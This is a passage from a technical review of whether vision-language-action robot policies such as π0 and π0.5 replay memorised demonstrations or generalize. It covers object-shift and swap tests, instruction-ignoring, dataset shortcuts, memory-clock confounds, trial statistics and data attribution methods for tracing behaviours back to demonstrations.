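Local interpolation would produce a gradual decline. The policy has learned how the movement should change when the target is slightly to one side, and it applies the same adjustment further out, where that adjustment is increasingly inaccurate. Across all ten tasks, the recordings also show products at two separate spots, so for some shifts the policy may be blending movements toward both.

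But a policy that recalls one chunk of actions at a time could also produce such a curve, because it can correct its course by switching between recordings. Most VLAs on LIBERO output relative movements, such as three centimeters down, which work anywhere on the table if the gripper is in the right position above the object. Recall could therefore work for small shifts and fail when the object never comes into the wrist camera's view.

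The average may also hide large differences between tasks. A 60% success rate could mean that every task succeeds 60% of the time, or that six out of ten tasks always succeed and the other four always fail. The second pattern is quite plausible for π0.5, which scored near 100% on many tasks in the position test and zero on many others. Even then, blind replay can't explain the tasks that succeed at 14 cm.

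### Why a swap is harder than a shift

π0.5 succeeded in about 60% of rollouts with a 14 cm shift but in only about 20% when objects traded places. Some swaps cover a longer distance, which may be part of the reason. Another difference is that a swap puts a different object where the target used to be, while a shift leaves that place empty.

Chen and colleagues tested shifting and swapping objects separately, then together. When they shifted the target by 10 cm, π0.5 followed it. When they swapped two objects and kept the original instruction, π0.5 often went for the wrong object, which was now in the target's familiar place. When they swapped the objects but put the wrong one just beside that place, π0.5 followed the wrong object to its shifted position in all nine trials.

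π0.5 appears to choose a target by its approximate place in the scene, and then uses its cameras to reach whatever is there instead of simply steering toward fixed coordinates. Li's policies may have worked similarly, since there was also an object at the old spot in those tests.

The problem also occurs outside simulation. Chen and colleagues trained a policy on 400 ordinary demonstrations. On a real robot arm, it succeeded in only 3 of 40 attempts when objects were in positions that weren't in the demonstrations.

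### Do the policies ignore their instructions?

Fei and colleagues concluded that VLAs largely ignore language. When they gave OpenVLA-OFT an empty instruction, its success on LIBERO-Object hardly changed. But Grachev and colleagues found with their retrieval policy that success on LIBERO-Object doesn't require language. Fei and colleagues also report that success fell significantly only on LIBERO-Long. This is puzzling, since LIBERO-Goal is the suite whose images don't reveal the task.

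Their other test is more convincing. They changed the instruction and the goal to a different object in the same scene, such as tomato sauce instead of alphabet soup. The success rate fell nearly to zero, and the robot tended to carry out the original task. Hou and Zhao (2026) found the same tendency in π0.5 when they changed the instruction's meaning but left the objects in place.

If π0 ignored language, it should do as well without an instruction as with one. It doesn't, as Li found by replacing the instruction with spaces:

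| Suite | π0, normal instruction | π0, blank instruction |
|---|---|---|
| LIBERO-Object | 98% | 28% |
| LIBERO-Goal | 95% | 16% |
| LIBERO-Spatial | 97% | 23% |

Some of the loss may occur because a blank instruction is unlike those the network was trained on. But π0 clearly depends on the instruction even in LIBERO-Object, where the images alone would be enough. This makes it harder to generalize from the nearly identical movements under a nonsense instruction. The models may differ, or the nonsense instruction may not have reached the policy, as with LIBERO-PRO's other changed instructions.

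Both sets of results make sense if the policy uses the instruction to select a familiar movement. Removing the instruction leaves no movement selected, and a new instruction selects whichever familiar movement fits it best. Chen and colleagues looked for this directly by running π0.5 in 381 rollouts with changed scenes or instructions. People then compared each movement with the original task, the requested task and the other tasks in the training data.

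In 52% of the rollouts, π0.5 carried out the original task, and in 15% it carried out another task from its training. In a few more, it combined parts of two familiar tasks, which brings the total for familiar behavior to 69%. For example, when told to put a plate on the cabinet, π0.5 could grasp the bowl cleanly and put that on the cabinet, as in its demonstrations. In 27% of the rollouts, it did what the new situation required, or came close. In the remaining 4%, its movements had no recognizable aim.

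Such labels require judgment, but a second person who labeled 117 of the rollouts mostly agreed on which showed familiar behavior (κ = 0.78, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance). The 69% also depends on the choice of tests. Two of them, the 10 cm shift and a rewording of the object's location, allow the familiar behavior to succeed. Without these two tests, 87% of the remaining 291 rollouts showed familiar behavior. GR00T N1.7 behaved similarly, with familiar behavior in 73% of rollouts and correct or nearly correct behavior in 14%.

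The 15% that switched to another task are the clearest evidence that the instruction was not ignored, because the scene was the same and only a response to the new words could have changed the movement.

In LIBERO-Object rollouts, Chen and colleagues also replaced π0.5's internal representation of the images and instruction at every step with one from the start of a different task. The arm ended up nearer to the other task's object in 109 of 200 rollouts, compared with none of 200 when they kept the original task's representation. The policy never completed the other task, which isn't surprising, since the replacement also cut it off from its current images. The experiment shows that this representation influences which object the arm heads for, but not that the movement is copied from a demonstration.

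### Joining two familiar tasks

If an instruction selects a whole movement from the demonstrations, a policy should struggle with a task that needs the first half of one movement and the second half of another. Li built 20 such tasks from LIBERO. In one, the robot must put the cream cheese on top of the cabinet after training on demonstrations that include putting the cream cheese in the bowl and putting the bowl on top of the cabinet. The demonstrations show how to reach both the cream cheese and the top of the cabinet, but none moves from one to the other.

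π0 succeeded in 9% of attempts, and the best of three other VLAs, UniVLA, in 21%. Steering π0 from one task's internal activity to the other's raised its success to 83%. A much simpler method also worked well: Li gave π0 the instruction for the first task and switched to the instruction for the second partway through, which led to 69% success. π0 could therefore leave one familiar movement and join another, but it rarely did so in response to a single new instruction.

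Newer models do better but still fail most of the time. In *Understanding and Mitigating the Video-Action Generalization Gap via Temporal Ratio*, Mishra, Chen and colleagues (2026) tested public checkpoints on recombined tasks based on Li's setup. π0 succeeded in 1.7% of attempts and π0.5 in 26.8%, compared with averages of 94.2% and 96.9% on the standard suites. π0.5's successes came almost entirely from the Goal and Spatial tasks, where its success rates were 41.7% and 36.7%. Its rate on the Object tasks was 2.3%.

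These tasks don't require a new kind of movement. A policy that recalled one chunk at a time could solve many of them by retrieving the grasp from one recording and the placement from another. π0 and π0.5 seem to fail these tasks most often because they can't choose the right familiar movement for each part.

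## Which cues set off the wrong movement?

When a policy produces the wrong familiar movement, some cue in its input must have triggered it. Before looking for that cue, a tester needs to know whether the robot is executing a stored movement or reaching accurately for a target it chose by a shortcut.

Suppose the red cup was on the left and the blue cup on the right in every demonstration. A tester swaps the cups and tells the robot to pick up the blue one, but it reaches to the right and picks up the red one. The tester can then move the red cup ten centimeters further and repeat the instruction. If the gripper closes on the spot where the red cup used to be, the robot is replaying a stored movement. If the gripper follows the red cup, the robot can adjust its reach and is only choosing the wrong target.

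Grant, Zhao and Wang (2026), in *Not All Features Are Created Equal*, triggered a stored movement on a real robot arm by recording π0.5's internal activity during one task and writing it into the model's action part during another. When they moved the first task's object 10–15 cm from its recorded position, the arm still went to the old coordinates in all 50 trials, and its gripper closed on air or on whatever block was there. They conclude that policies like this one run motor programs tied to fixed coordinates.

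The experiment doesn't fully support that conclusion. Without the inserted activity, the same policy went to the moved object. The researchers also overwrote layers 16 and 17 of the 18-layer action component. If the numbering starts at zero, those are the last two layers, so the network had almost no computation left that could make it depart from the recording.

The opposite fault appears in *Robust Skills, Brittle Grounding* (Emukpere, Deffayet and Renders, 2026), a study of picking one object out of several. As the researchers varied the objects' positions more widely, SmolVLA and π0.5 remained much better at picking up any object than at picking up the one named in the instruction. Chen and colleagues' π0.5 showed the same fault in the nine trials where it followed the wrong object to its shifted position.

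### The scene or the words

A wrong choice can have different causes. In *Seeing Is Not Reaching*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026) left LIBERO-Object scenes unchanged, asked six VLAs for a different object, and recorded where the gripper first closed. Three of them, including OpenVLA-OFT and SmolVLA, responded to the scene and went where the scene's usual task would have taken them. π0, π0-FAST and, in most episodes, π0.5 responded to the object's name and went to where that object had stood in training.

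Zhang and colleagues then tested how the instruction affects π0.5's movements. The part of the model that produces actions can receive the instruction directly or through the image, where the object's name can mark the matching part of the picture. They blocked one route at a time in 200 episodes with a moved target. The unmodified model reached the target in 29 episodes. It reached the target in 64 episodes with the direct route blocked, and in none with the image route blocked. In the original scenes, blocking the direct route made almost no difference (199 of 200 reaches succeeded). So π0.5 can sometimes find a named object, but the direct route often sends the arm to the object's old place.

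The researchers raised π0.5's success on the LIBERO-Object position test from 16.6% to 40.8% by strengthening one influence and subtracting the other as the model generated its actions. They didn't retrain the model, so it must already have been able to make many of the movements that the new positions required. This is good evidence that many of its failures came from choosing the wrong movement, not from being unable to make the right one. That doesn't explain the failures with the barbecue sauce, where the model showed little sign of matching the name to the object and neither correction helped.

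### How a patchwork of datasets creates shortcuts

Cues like these come from the training data. Xing, Luo and colleagues (2025), in *Shortcut Learning in Generalist Robot Policies*, studied Open X-Embodiment, a collection of over a million episodes that many laboratories recorded separately. Each laboratory's sub-dataset tends to have its own tasks and only a few scenes and camera positions, which also differ from those of other laboratories. Of 182,158 distinct tasks, only 165 occur in more than one sub-dataset. The background or camera angle can therefore reveal which sub-dataset an image comes from and which tasks are likely. When Xing and colleagues told three policies trained on this collection to put a spoon on a towel, all three went to pick up a Coke can, a task from a different sub-dataset.

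Their formal argument divides what varies between episodes into u, which should determine the action (such as the object's position and the instruction), and v, which should not (such as the viewpoint). They assume that u and v are independent within each sub-dataset and combine two sub-datasets of equal weight. The normalized mutual information Ī measures how much v reveals about u, from 0 (nothing) to 1 (everything). If the two sub-datasets have no tasks and no viewpoints in common, then

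Ī = 4 / (C + 4)

where C measures variety. It is the sum of four entropies in bits, one for u and one for v in each sub-dataset. With one task and one viewpoint in each, C = 0 and Ī = 1, so the viewpoint reveals the task completely. With four equally likely tasks and four equally likely viewpoints in each, every entropy is 2 bits, C = 8 and Ī = 1/3. The viewpoint still reveals the sub-dataset, which narrows eight possible tasks to four. Variety within sub-datasets dilutes the shortcut but can't remove it.

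Overlap between the sub-datasets can. Xing and colleagues give the bound

Ī ≤ 1 − C / (C + 4 − O)

where O runs from 0, for no shared tasks or viewpoints, to 4, when both sub-datasets contain all of them. At O = 4 the bound is zero, but this is not correct in general. Suppose that 90% of the episodes in one sub-dataset involve a cup and 90% come from the left camera, while both figures are 10% in the other. Everything overlaps, yet in the combined data a left-camera image goes with the cup 82% of the time, compared with 50% overall. For the correlation to vanish, the sub-datasets must also contain either the tasks or the viewpoints in the same proportions.

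To test the argument, the researchers trained a diffusion policy, a small VLA called MiniVLA, and π0 on two groups of LIBERO-Spatial demonstrations, each with its own bowl positions and camera angles. They then tested the policies on each group's bowl positions with the other group's camera angles. In the worst conditions, every model failed completely on these swapped pairings. Success rose above zero when the researchers widened each group's range of camera angles or brought the two ranges closer together. More bowl positions helped the two VLAs but not the diffusion policy, which received no instructions.

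More variety in the demonstrations sometimes made policies perform worse. When the researchers increased the number of viewpoints from 2 to 10 but used each viewpoint for only one task, MiniVLA's success on new pairings of viewpoint and task fell to zero, because the viewpoint alone now identified the task.

They also fine-tuned π0 on a real arm. In 20 demonstrations filmed by the left camera, the robot put a tissue bag on a plate, and in 20 filmed by the right camera, it did the same with a snack bag. Both bags were always on the table. In the tests, the researchers swapped the cameras, and people scored each video 1 for a clear shortcut, 0.5 for an unclear case and 0 for none:

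| Training data | Average shortcut score | Success with cameras swapped |
|---|---|---|
| Original demonstrations | 0.6 | 20% |
| With a third object, filmed by both cameras | 0 | 75% |
| With artificial images from the other camera's viewpoint | 0.15 | 55% |

The new demonstrations never show the snack bag from the left or the tissue bag from the right. They help because each camera now appears with two instructions, so the policy has to use the words. When they make up half the data, Ī falls from 1 to 0.4. There were only ten trials per condition, and the comparison doesn't include a policy trained on as many extra demonstrations of the original kind, so part of the gain may come from having more data.

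Another remedy, pasting objects into each other's scenes, lowered π0's shortcut score from 1.0 in simulation and from 0.8 on the real arm, where a banana and a watermelon had each appeared with only one camera and background.

### Why the instruction is easy to ignore

If each scene in the training data goes with one instruction, the words add nothing to the image. Several groups have put this as a bound on the training loss, among them *Seeing to Act, Prompting to Specify* (2025) and Xu, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *APT*:

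0 ≤ H(a | v) − H(a | v, ℓ) ≤ H(ℓ | v)

Here a is the action, v is now the image and ℓ is the instruction. H(a | v) is the lowest loss a policy can reach from images alone, and H(a | v, ℓ) is the lowest loss it can reach with the instruction as well. The difference can't exceed H(ℓ | v), the uncertainty about the instruction given the image. If a scene appears with one instruction 99% of the time and a second instruction 1% of the time, this uncertainty is 0.08 bits. Ignoring language then raises the lowest reachable loss by at most 0.08 bits per prediction, so training does little to make the policy use the instruction.

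Training can put little pressure on a policy to use the instruction even when a scene allows several tasks. At the start of a LIBERO-Goal episode, ten tasks are possible, which leaves about 3.3 bits of uncertainty. Once the gripper is holding the bowl above the stove, the image shows which task is under way. In most frames of a recording, the policy no longer needs the instruction to identify the task.

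Lian, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *LangForce*, measured how far a policy can get without language by training one on LIBERO with no instructions at all:

| Suite | Trained without instructions | Trained with instructions |
|---|---|---|
| LIBERO-Spatial | 90.2% | 97.8% |
| LIBERO-Object | 99.6% | 98.8% |
| LIBERO-Long | 86.0% | 92.0% |
| LIBERO-Goal | 9.8% | 97.4% |

The score on LIBERO-Goal is about what a policy would get by guessing one of the ten tasks.

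Li's tests of π0 with a blank instruction showed that a policy can depend on its instruction, but the degree varies widely among policies. When Grant and colleagues left the instruction blank on LIBERO-Object, OpenVLA-OFT succeeded 96.0% of the time, π0.5 31.6% and SmolVLA 0%. A policy can also depend on the words without using their meaning. When the researchers told π0.5 not to do a task, it did the task in 29 of 30 rollouts.

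When the instruction and the scene point to different tasks, a VLA can follow the scene. Fang, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *When Vision Overrides Language*, gave VLAs new but feasible instructions in LIBERO scenes. π0.5 completed the requested task in 13.2% of rollouts and the scene's original task in 60.9%. For one group of tasks, the researchers kept the instructions the same but removed the object used in the original task, and π0.5's success rate rose from 24.4% to 54.4%. The model could do many of the requested tasks, but the familiar object had often kept it from doing them.

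Xu and colleagues tried to remove the incentive to ignore instructions by changing the order of training. They first trained the action part of the policy on images and actions alone, then added the instructions. They reasoned that a policy that already predicts well from images can lower its loss further only by using the instructions. In simulated pick-and-place tasks with unfamiliar objects, this raised the success rate to 84%, from 56% when everything was trained together.

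### Past actions and elapsed time

Misleading cues can also come from the robot's own past. In 2019, de Haan, Jayaraman and Levine called the general problem causal confusion, in which a policy relies on something that accompanies the right action but doesn't cause it. For example, if a dashboard lamp lights up whenever the driver brakes, a network trained on recordings of the driver may learn to brake when the lamp is on. When the network drives, the lamp stays off until the network brakes, so the network may never brake.

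In the copycat problem, the misleading cue is the previous action. At 50 steps a second, each action is nearly the same as the one before, so a policy that receives its past actions can reach a low training loss by repeating the latest one. During a rollout, it may keep still because it was still a moment ago. Past images can cause the same problem, since the policy can infer from them how the robot has been moving.

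Most VLAs receive only the current observation or a short history, as Zhang and An (2026) note in *Is Your Robot's Memory Just a Clock?*, but some tasks need a longer memory. For example, a robot that must pick up a cube three times and then press a button sees almost the same scene before each pick. In reviewing earlier work on memory, Zhang and An find that policies may store their history but barely use it, and that long histories can introduce misleading correlations. In their own experiments, they identify one such correlation, between elapsed time and progress.

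They studied a VLA built on π0.5 that keeps 32 images, spaced evenly over the episode so far, each with a time stamp. In simulation, they made the robot hold still twice for five seconds. They ran the same 50 episodes with and without these pauses, and once more with the pauses left out of the memory:

| Condition | Repeated picking | Repeated swinging |
|---|---|---|
| No pauses | 47 of 50 | 44 of 50 |
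| Two pauses | 16 of 50 | 10 of 50 |
| Two pauses, hidden from memory | 45 of 50 | 47 of 50 |

In nearly all the additional failures, the robot pressed the button too early. In the picking task, all 16 episodes that required a single pick still succeeded with pauses, but all 34 that required more failed. The policy succeeded again when the pauses were hidden, so the cause must be its memory of the pause rather than the interruption itself. The robot's movements were well formed throughout, and only the decision to stop was wrong.

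A policy can learn to rely on elapsed time because demonstrators work at a steady pace. In the picking demonstrations, elapsed time alone predicted the number of completed picks with 89% accuracy. In regular three-repetition demonstrations from two real robot datasets, the figure was over 92%. Zhang and An also ran a test with no pauses, changing only the time stamps. When the clock ran 1.5 times as fast, success at picking fell from 47 to 18, and every failure was an early press. When the clock ran at half speed, the robot made extra picks.

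In tests with pauses, a policy trained without time stamps still succeeded in only 21 picking episodes and 14 swinging episodes, because images of the idle robot filled part of its memory. Adding pauses to the training data didn't solve the problem either, and it made the policy worse at counting when there were no pauses.

The robot did better with a memory that advances only when something changes and keeps one image of each uneventful stretch. On the swinging task, when the robot grasped at empty air, this memory raised success from 13 to 43 out of 50 without retraining. The method relies on contact and force readings from the simulator. It also sometimes treats a real repetition as an uneventful stretch, because each pick ends with the cube back on the table and the arm back where it started.

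## How can a tester tell recall from generalization?

No single test shows whether a policy recalls its demonstrations, because every result has more than one explanation. A tester can rule out explanations one at a time, starting with measurements on the recordings and ending with changes inside the network. The easier steps come first because they determine which results from the harder steps can be interpreted.

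### Before running the policy

The tester first measures how far each test case is from the training data. For a cup on a table, this is the distance to the nearest recorded cup position. If that distance is within the gripper's error tolerance, a copied movement works, so only successes at greater distances count as evidence of generalization. Image differences are a poor substitute for this distance, because a new tablecloth changes most of the pixels while moving the cup 5 cm changes few.

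Next, the tester runs replay and nearest-neighbor controllers on the same test cases. If they succeed on a case, it can't distinguish recall from generalization. If only the policy succeeds, it may be generalizing, but a nearest-neighbor controller can also fail just because it measures similarity poorly, as Pan and colleagues' may have done on Tool-Hang. Its failure is stronger evidence of generalization if it had a learned encoder and the tester tuned its settings on starting positions outside the test set.

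### Comparing movements

The policy's actions come next. Sun, Simchowitz and Song (2026), in *Beyond Validation Loss*, compared them with the training data by a ratio:

R = (average distance from the policy's actions to the nearest training action) / (average distance from held-out expert actions to the nearest training action)

R is 0 when the policy copies the recordings exactly and 1 when its actions are no closer to them than a fresh demonstration is. The researchers trained two diffusion policies on separate sets of 200 demonstrations of the same simulated task and kept 600 others for comparison. R fell for both policies as training continued.

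A low R is not enough to show that a policy copies, because a policy that has learned the typical movement also comes closer to the recordings than a new person does, as the held-out reference of Grachev and colleagues illustrated. Sun and colleagues have a second measurement that avoids this problem, though it requires training the policy twice, on different recordings. They gave both policies the same held-out observations and starting noise, and found that the outputs first became more alike and later less alike. The typical movement is the same in both training sets, so the later divergence suggests that each policy was fitting its own recordings.

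When a tester has only one policy, comparing its movements with the recorded ones is most useful in situations where the nearest recorded movement would fail. A near copy in such a situation suggests recall, while a successful movement far from every recording rules out simple copying. A failed movement far from every recording is not evidence of either recall or generalization, because the policy may be doing neither. The similarity score from He and colleagues needs the same precaution.

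### Changing the scene

The tester then changes one thing at a time. If the tester moves the target well beyond the recorded positions and the gripper still goes to it, the policy is not replaying a fixed movement. If the gripper goes to the old position, the policy may be recalling a movement or choosing its target by location.

Removing the target object is informative mainly if the arm then stops or searches, because it evidently isn't replaying a stored movement regardless of the scene.

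Swapping two objects helps show whether a policy selects an object by its identity or by its place. If the gripper takes the wrong object from the familiar place, the tester moves that object slightly to one side and repeats the test, as with the red and blue cups, before concluding that the policy replayed a movement.

A tester can also keep the instruction and change the image. *LA4VLA* (2026) describes such a test with pairs of opposite instructions. With the usual image, the predicted movements ended on the correct sides, but with an image that didn't belong to the task, the endpoints for the two instructions were no longer clearly separated. *LA4VLA* concludes that standard training doesn't tie actions robustly to language. The mismatched image was unfamiliar, though, so even a policy that uses the words might have failed. The result shows that the policy's apparent ability to follow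 instructions depended on the image, but it doesn't show that the policy ignores language.

### Changing one input inside the policy

In the last step, the tester alters one signal inside the policy without changing the camera images. Singh and Kanjilal did this by shuffling the object positions that their policy received. If the robot's movement follows the altered signal, the policy is using it. If the movement doesn't change, the policy may not need the signal, or it may be getting the same information from another source.

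Results for π0.5 in *VLA-Trace* (2026) show how misleading this step can be. The table gives success rates when the model could not read certain inputs directly while it generated actions:

| Blocked input | LIBERO-Goal | LIBERO-Long | Average of four suites |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 96.0% | 93.5% | 96.9% |
| Instruction | 97.0% | 86.0% | 95.6% |
| Start marker and line break | 97.5% | 57.5% | 88.4% |
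| Images | 4.0% | 0.0% | 1.0% |

Blocking the instruction lowered π0.5's score by only 1.3 points on average, but the words must still have reached the actions indirectly, probably through the model's processing of the images. A policy without instructions scores only about 10% on LIBERO-Goal, so the small drop doesn't prove that π0.5 ignores language.

Blocking two markers that carry no information about the task did far more damage than blocking the instruction. A drop in success therefore doesn't measure how much the policy uses an input's content, because the network may break when part of its usual input is missing. Testers need a control that makes a comparable change to something irrelevant, like these markers.

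### Controls

A failure on a changed task is evidence about the policy only if the task is possible. The best proof is that another policy, or a person steering the same robot, has completed it. Testers can also use geometry to identify impossible tasks. Singh and Kanjilal, for example, set the limit of the arm's reach at 85.5 cm from the robot's base. Such a limit can't bias the result because it doesn't depend on what the policy did.

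The tester also has to log the text that enters the network during each rollout. Checking the task file isn't enough, because the network may still receive the old instruction, as happened in some LIBERO-PRO evaluations.

Finally, the tester records where each failed movement ends, for example where the gripper first closes. An arm can have a success rate of zero because it always returns to the old position, because it reaches the new one and drops the object, or because it never moves. In one of Fei and colleagues' tests with a replaced goal, the robot was supposed to pick up tomato sauce but went through the movement for butter, which is much better evidence of a learned association than a failure alone. The tester should decide in advance how close to the old position counts as "at" it.

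### How many trials?

A success rate from a few rollouts can be far from the policy's true rate. A confidence interval gives the range of true rates that fit the count reasonably well. For an observed rate p in n independent trials, a standard 95% interval, the Wilson interval, is

(p + z²/2n ± z√(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)) / (1 + z²/n), with z = 1.96

For 7 successes in 10 trials, this gives 40% to 89%. More trials narrow the interval slowly:

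| Trials | Interval if half succeed | Interval if none succeed |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 24–76% | 0–28% |
| 50 | 37–63% | 0–7% |
| 200 | 43–57% | 0–2% |
| 2,000 | 48–52% | 0–0.2% |

Most claims about memorization compare two success rates, which is harder than estimating one. With 10 trials per condition, even 9 successes against 4 falls short of significance at the usual 0.05 threshold. Fisher's exact test, a standard test for comparing small counts, gives p = 0.057. Ten trials per condition can support only very large differences, such as ten successes against none. To detect a real drop from 80% to 60% four times out of five, a tester needs about 80 trials per condition.

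Even 40 real-robot trials per method can be too few to show that one method is better than another. In *TUCO*, Zhu, Zhao and colleagues (2026) compared ways of choosing simulated demonstrations to add to real ones. On a cube-stacking task, the robot succeeded 75% of the time with their method and 57.5% of the time with random choice. The difference was not statistically significant after they corrected for six comparisons.

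The formula also assumes independent trials. On LIBERO-Goal, π0.5 handled four of ten rearranged layouts. For estimating the share of rearrangements it can handle, n is 10 no matter how many rollouts each layout gets, and the interval runs from 17% to 69%.

Success rates can also vary between training runs, and testing a single network can't measure that variation. In *From 12 to 200 Demonstrations* (2026), four copies of SmolVLA were trained on the same 200 demonstrations with different random seeds and tested on a low-cost arm. They succeeded in 1, 3, 4 and 7 of 10 episodes. Most of the difference came from episodes in which the arm never started moving, which numbered 8, 7, 4 and 0, respectively. A tester with only one of these copies could have reported a success rate as low as 10% or as high as 70%, and might have attributed the failures to memorization.

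Even the same network can give different results at the same placement. When the researchers repeated tests, the policy succeeded in 39 of the 56 cases where it had succeeded earlier and in 23 of the 44 where it had failed. One rollout per position therefore doesn't reliably show where a policy works.

### An invented example

All the numbers in this example are invented. A policy has learned to pick up a cup from 50 demonstrations, all with the cup in a small area of the table, and its gripper tolerates an error of 1.5 cm. The tester runs the policy and a nearest-neighbor baseline at 50 different positions for each distance from the recordings:

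| Distance to nearest recorded position | Policy | Baseline |
|---|---|---|
| Under 1 cm | 48 of 50 (87–99%) | 46 of 50 (81–97%) |
| 5 cm | 41 of 50 (69–90%) | 18 of 50 (24–50%) |
| 15 cm | 12 of 50 (14–37%) | 1 of 50 (0–10%) |

A person steering the robot picks up the cup at each of the 50 farthest positions, so those tasks are possible. According to the log, the policy received the correct instruction every time.

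In the top row, the baseline does about as well as the policy, so the result isn't evidence for either recall or generalization. At 5 cm, the policy clearly beats the baseline, and R for its successful movements is 1.4. Those movements are farther from the recordings than a fresh demonstration would be, so the policy isn't just copying there.

At 15 cm the policy fails 38 times. In 29 of these failures (76%, with an interval of 61–87%), the gripper first closes inside the recorded area, where there is no cup, and R is 0.1. These 29 movements are near copies of demonstrations but wrong for the scene, which is what we would expect from recall. In 3 of the other failures the gripper first closes beside the cup, and in 6 it closes somewhere else. The 12 successes have R = 1.9.

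This policy adapts its movement to small shifts in the cup's position and usually repeats a recorded movement after large ones. Its successes at 5 cm show that it does more than memorize, but the 29 copies rule out an unqualified claim that it generalizes to new positions. We can't tell from the counts why it repeats recorded movements. It may fail to locate the distant cup, or it may locate the cup but be unable to produce the reach. Changing its internal estimate of the cup's position could help distinguish these explanations.

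With ten trials per row and similar rates, the policy might have scored 2 of 10 in the bottom row and the baseline 0 of 10. The intervals would be 6–51% and 0–28%, so the tester could not have said whether the policy did better than the baseline.

### Tracing a behavior to its demonstrations

A robot's movement can resemble a demonstration that had little effect on it. Data attribution estimates how the policy's behavior would change if a given demonstration had been given more weight in training or left out.

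The usual tool is the influence function. Agia, Sinha and colleagues (2025), in *CUPID*, adapted it to robot policies. For a recorded pair (o, a) and an action a′ that the robot took at observation o′, the influence is

−∇log π(a′ | o′)ᵀ H⁻¹ ∇ℓ(o, a)

Here ∇ℓ(o, a) describes how the training loss on the recorded pair changes with each of the network's parameters. H is the matrix of second derivatives of the whole training loss, which the formula uses to estimate how the parameters would shift if the pair had slightly more weight. The remaining factor, ∇log π(a′ | o′), converts that shift into a change in the probability of the robot's action. A positive result means more weight on the pair would have made the action more likely.

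To score a demonstration's effect on success, Agia and colleagues add up the influence of each of its steps on each step of a rollout, multiply the sum by +1 if the rollout succeeded and −1 if it failed, and average over rollouts. The influences before this multiplication are the relevant ones for testing recall, because they concern where an action came from rather than whether it was good.

The influence function is only a linear approximation. Suppose a policy always outputs the same number, which it learns from the recorded actions 1, 1 and 4 by minimizing squared error. It outputs their average, 2. The influence function predicts that removing the 4 will lower the output by (4 − 2)/3, to about 1.33, but retraining without it gives 1. The prediction has the right direction but underestimates the change, which is often good enough for ranking demonstrations.

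Computing the scores for a whole dataset takes about as much compute as training the policy, according to Agia and colleagues. They also use 100 rollouts per task in simulation and 25 on a real robot. Until recently, the calculation required too much compute to be practical for large models. In *ATHENA*, Xu, Wang and colleagues (2026) estimate that the standard calculation for π0 on 50 tasks would take about 8,055 GPU-hours. They cut this to about 26 by compressing the gradients layer by layer and keeping only the main directions of the matrix.

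Dass, Khaddaj and colleagues (2025), in *DataMIL*, estimated the effect of training examples more directly. They trained policies on many random subsets of the data and fitted a linear model that predicts each policy's performance from the examples in its subset. For larger policies, where so much retraining would take too much compute, they differentiated through the training process instead. They usually scored groups of examples, because a single example's effect is too small to measure reliably.

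### Does removing the demonstrations change the behavior?

Testers can check any such score by removing the demonstrations it singles out and retraining the policy. Agia and colleagues did this with a policy that had learned a shortcut. Their robot had to pull a book from a shelf, horizontally if nothing lay on top of it and vertically if another book lay there. In the demonstrations, most horizontal pulls happened against a white background. The trained policy often pulled horizontally whenever the background was white, and the book on top fell. It succeeded in 44% of 25 rollouts. The influence scores singled out the horizontal pulls with a white background, and after the researchers filtered the data and retrained, success rose to 84%. The intervals for the two rates, 27–63% and 65–94%, narrowly miss each other.

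In another task, the robot slid a bin under a shelf in two-thirds of the demonstrations and lifted it there in the rest. After the researchers changed the bin's weight distribution, sliding failed every time, and the policy always slid the bin. Retraining on data chosen by influence made it lift more often and raised success to 84–88%. This result is the most relevant to memorization because the policy changed how it moved the bin as well as how often it succeeded.

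Other groups have confirmed that selecting demonstrations by score works better than selecting them at random. Zhu and colleagues tested several methods on three real-robot tasks, each time choosing 600 of 1,200 simulated demonstrations. Average success was 73.3% with CUPID's scores, 62.5% with DataMIL's and 25.8% with random choice. Xu and colleagues dropped a third of the demonstrations for six real tasks and got 68% success, compared with 50% when they dropped a random third and 60% when they kept all the data. Each of these last three figures comes from 150 trials, so the lead over random removal is clear, but the lead over the full dataset could be chance.

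Most of these checks measure success, though, and success can rise because the method found demonstrations that are bad for any policy. Xu and colleagues chose data using π0, then trained π0.5 on it. Removing a tenth of the demonstrations raised π0.5's success rate in ordinary scenes from 57.0% to 67.3%. This suggests that the scores partly reflect a demonstration's general quality rather than which recording a particular policy copied.

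*Which Rollout Taught It That?* (2026) planted a behavior with a known cause in language models and tried to trace it back to that cause. In two of three training runs, ranking training examples by gradient size alone, which ignores the behavior, matched or beat the best attribution method. The robot studies would be more convincing if they also compared their results with this ranking, because a demonstration with large gradients can rank highly for almost any behavior.

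Near-duplicate demonstrations make recall especially hard to test. If two recordings are almost the same, removing either one changes little, and the policy would lose the movement only if both were removed. CUPID misses this because it scores demonstrations one by one. Zhu and colleagues' method also accounts for whether a demonstration affects the same rollouts as those already chosen. In transfer between two simulators, this improved success by 2.1 points on average over ranking by CUPID's score alone.

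One retraining run isn't enough either. *What Demonstration Curation Metrics Do to Your Policy* (2026) reports that success varied by ±41.7 points across three seeds when demonstrations were selected using a nearest-neighbor measure. A good test of recall would remove the demonstrations that most influenced one wrong movement, retrain several times, and check whether that movement disappears more often than when the same number of demonstrations are removed at random.

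### Why validation loss is a poor detector

In most of machine learning, the standard sign of memorization is a gap between training loss and held-out loss. For robot policies, both large and small gaps are hard to interpret.

A low validation loss doesn't rule out recall. The held-out demonstrations usually come from the same table as the training demonstrations, with the objects in nearly the same places, so a policy that copies the nearest recording predicts them well. A tester would need to measure the loss on demonstrations with the objects in new places.

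A high validation loss doesn't prove recall, because demonstrators can do the same task in different ways. Suppose half the held-out demonstrations pass the cup on the right (+1) and half on the left (−1). A policy that always goes right avoids the cup, but its squared error is 0 on one half and 4 on the other, for an average of 2. A policy that always outputs 0 would have a lower average error of 1, even though it drives the gripper into the cup.

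The loss also covers only observations from demonstrations, while a robot running the policy soon encounters others. *Physical AI* (2026), a survey, cites a comparison of six learning methods on eight tasks in which low validation loss did not guarantee success. Dass and colleagues also call the loss a noisy predictor of performance, but they found it useful for choosing data. On a simulated task, choosing data by held-out loss instead of measured success made the resulting policy only slightly worse.

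Averaging the loss over noise levels hides much of what it could reveal about memorization. Sun and colleagues examined each level separately. Late in training, the loss on training data had fallen at every noise level, but the loss on held-out data had risen at low noise levels, where in theory a single stored chunk dominates. The increase was larger for observations with few similar recordings.

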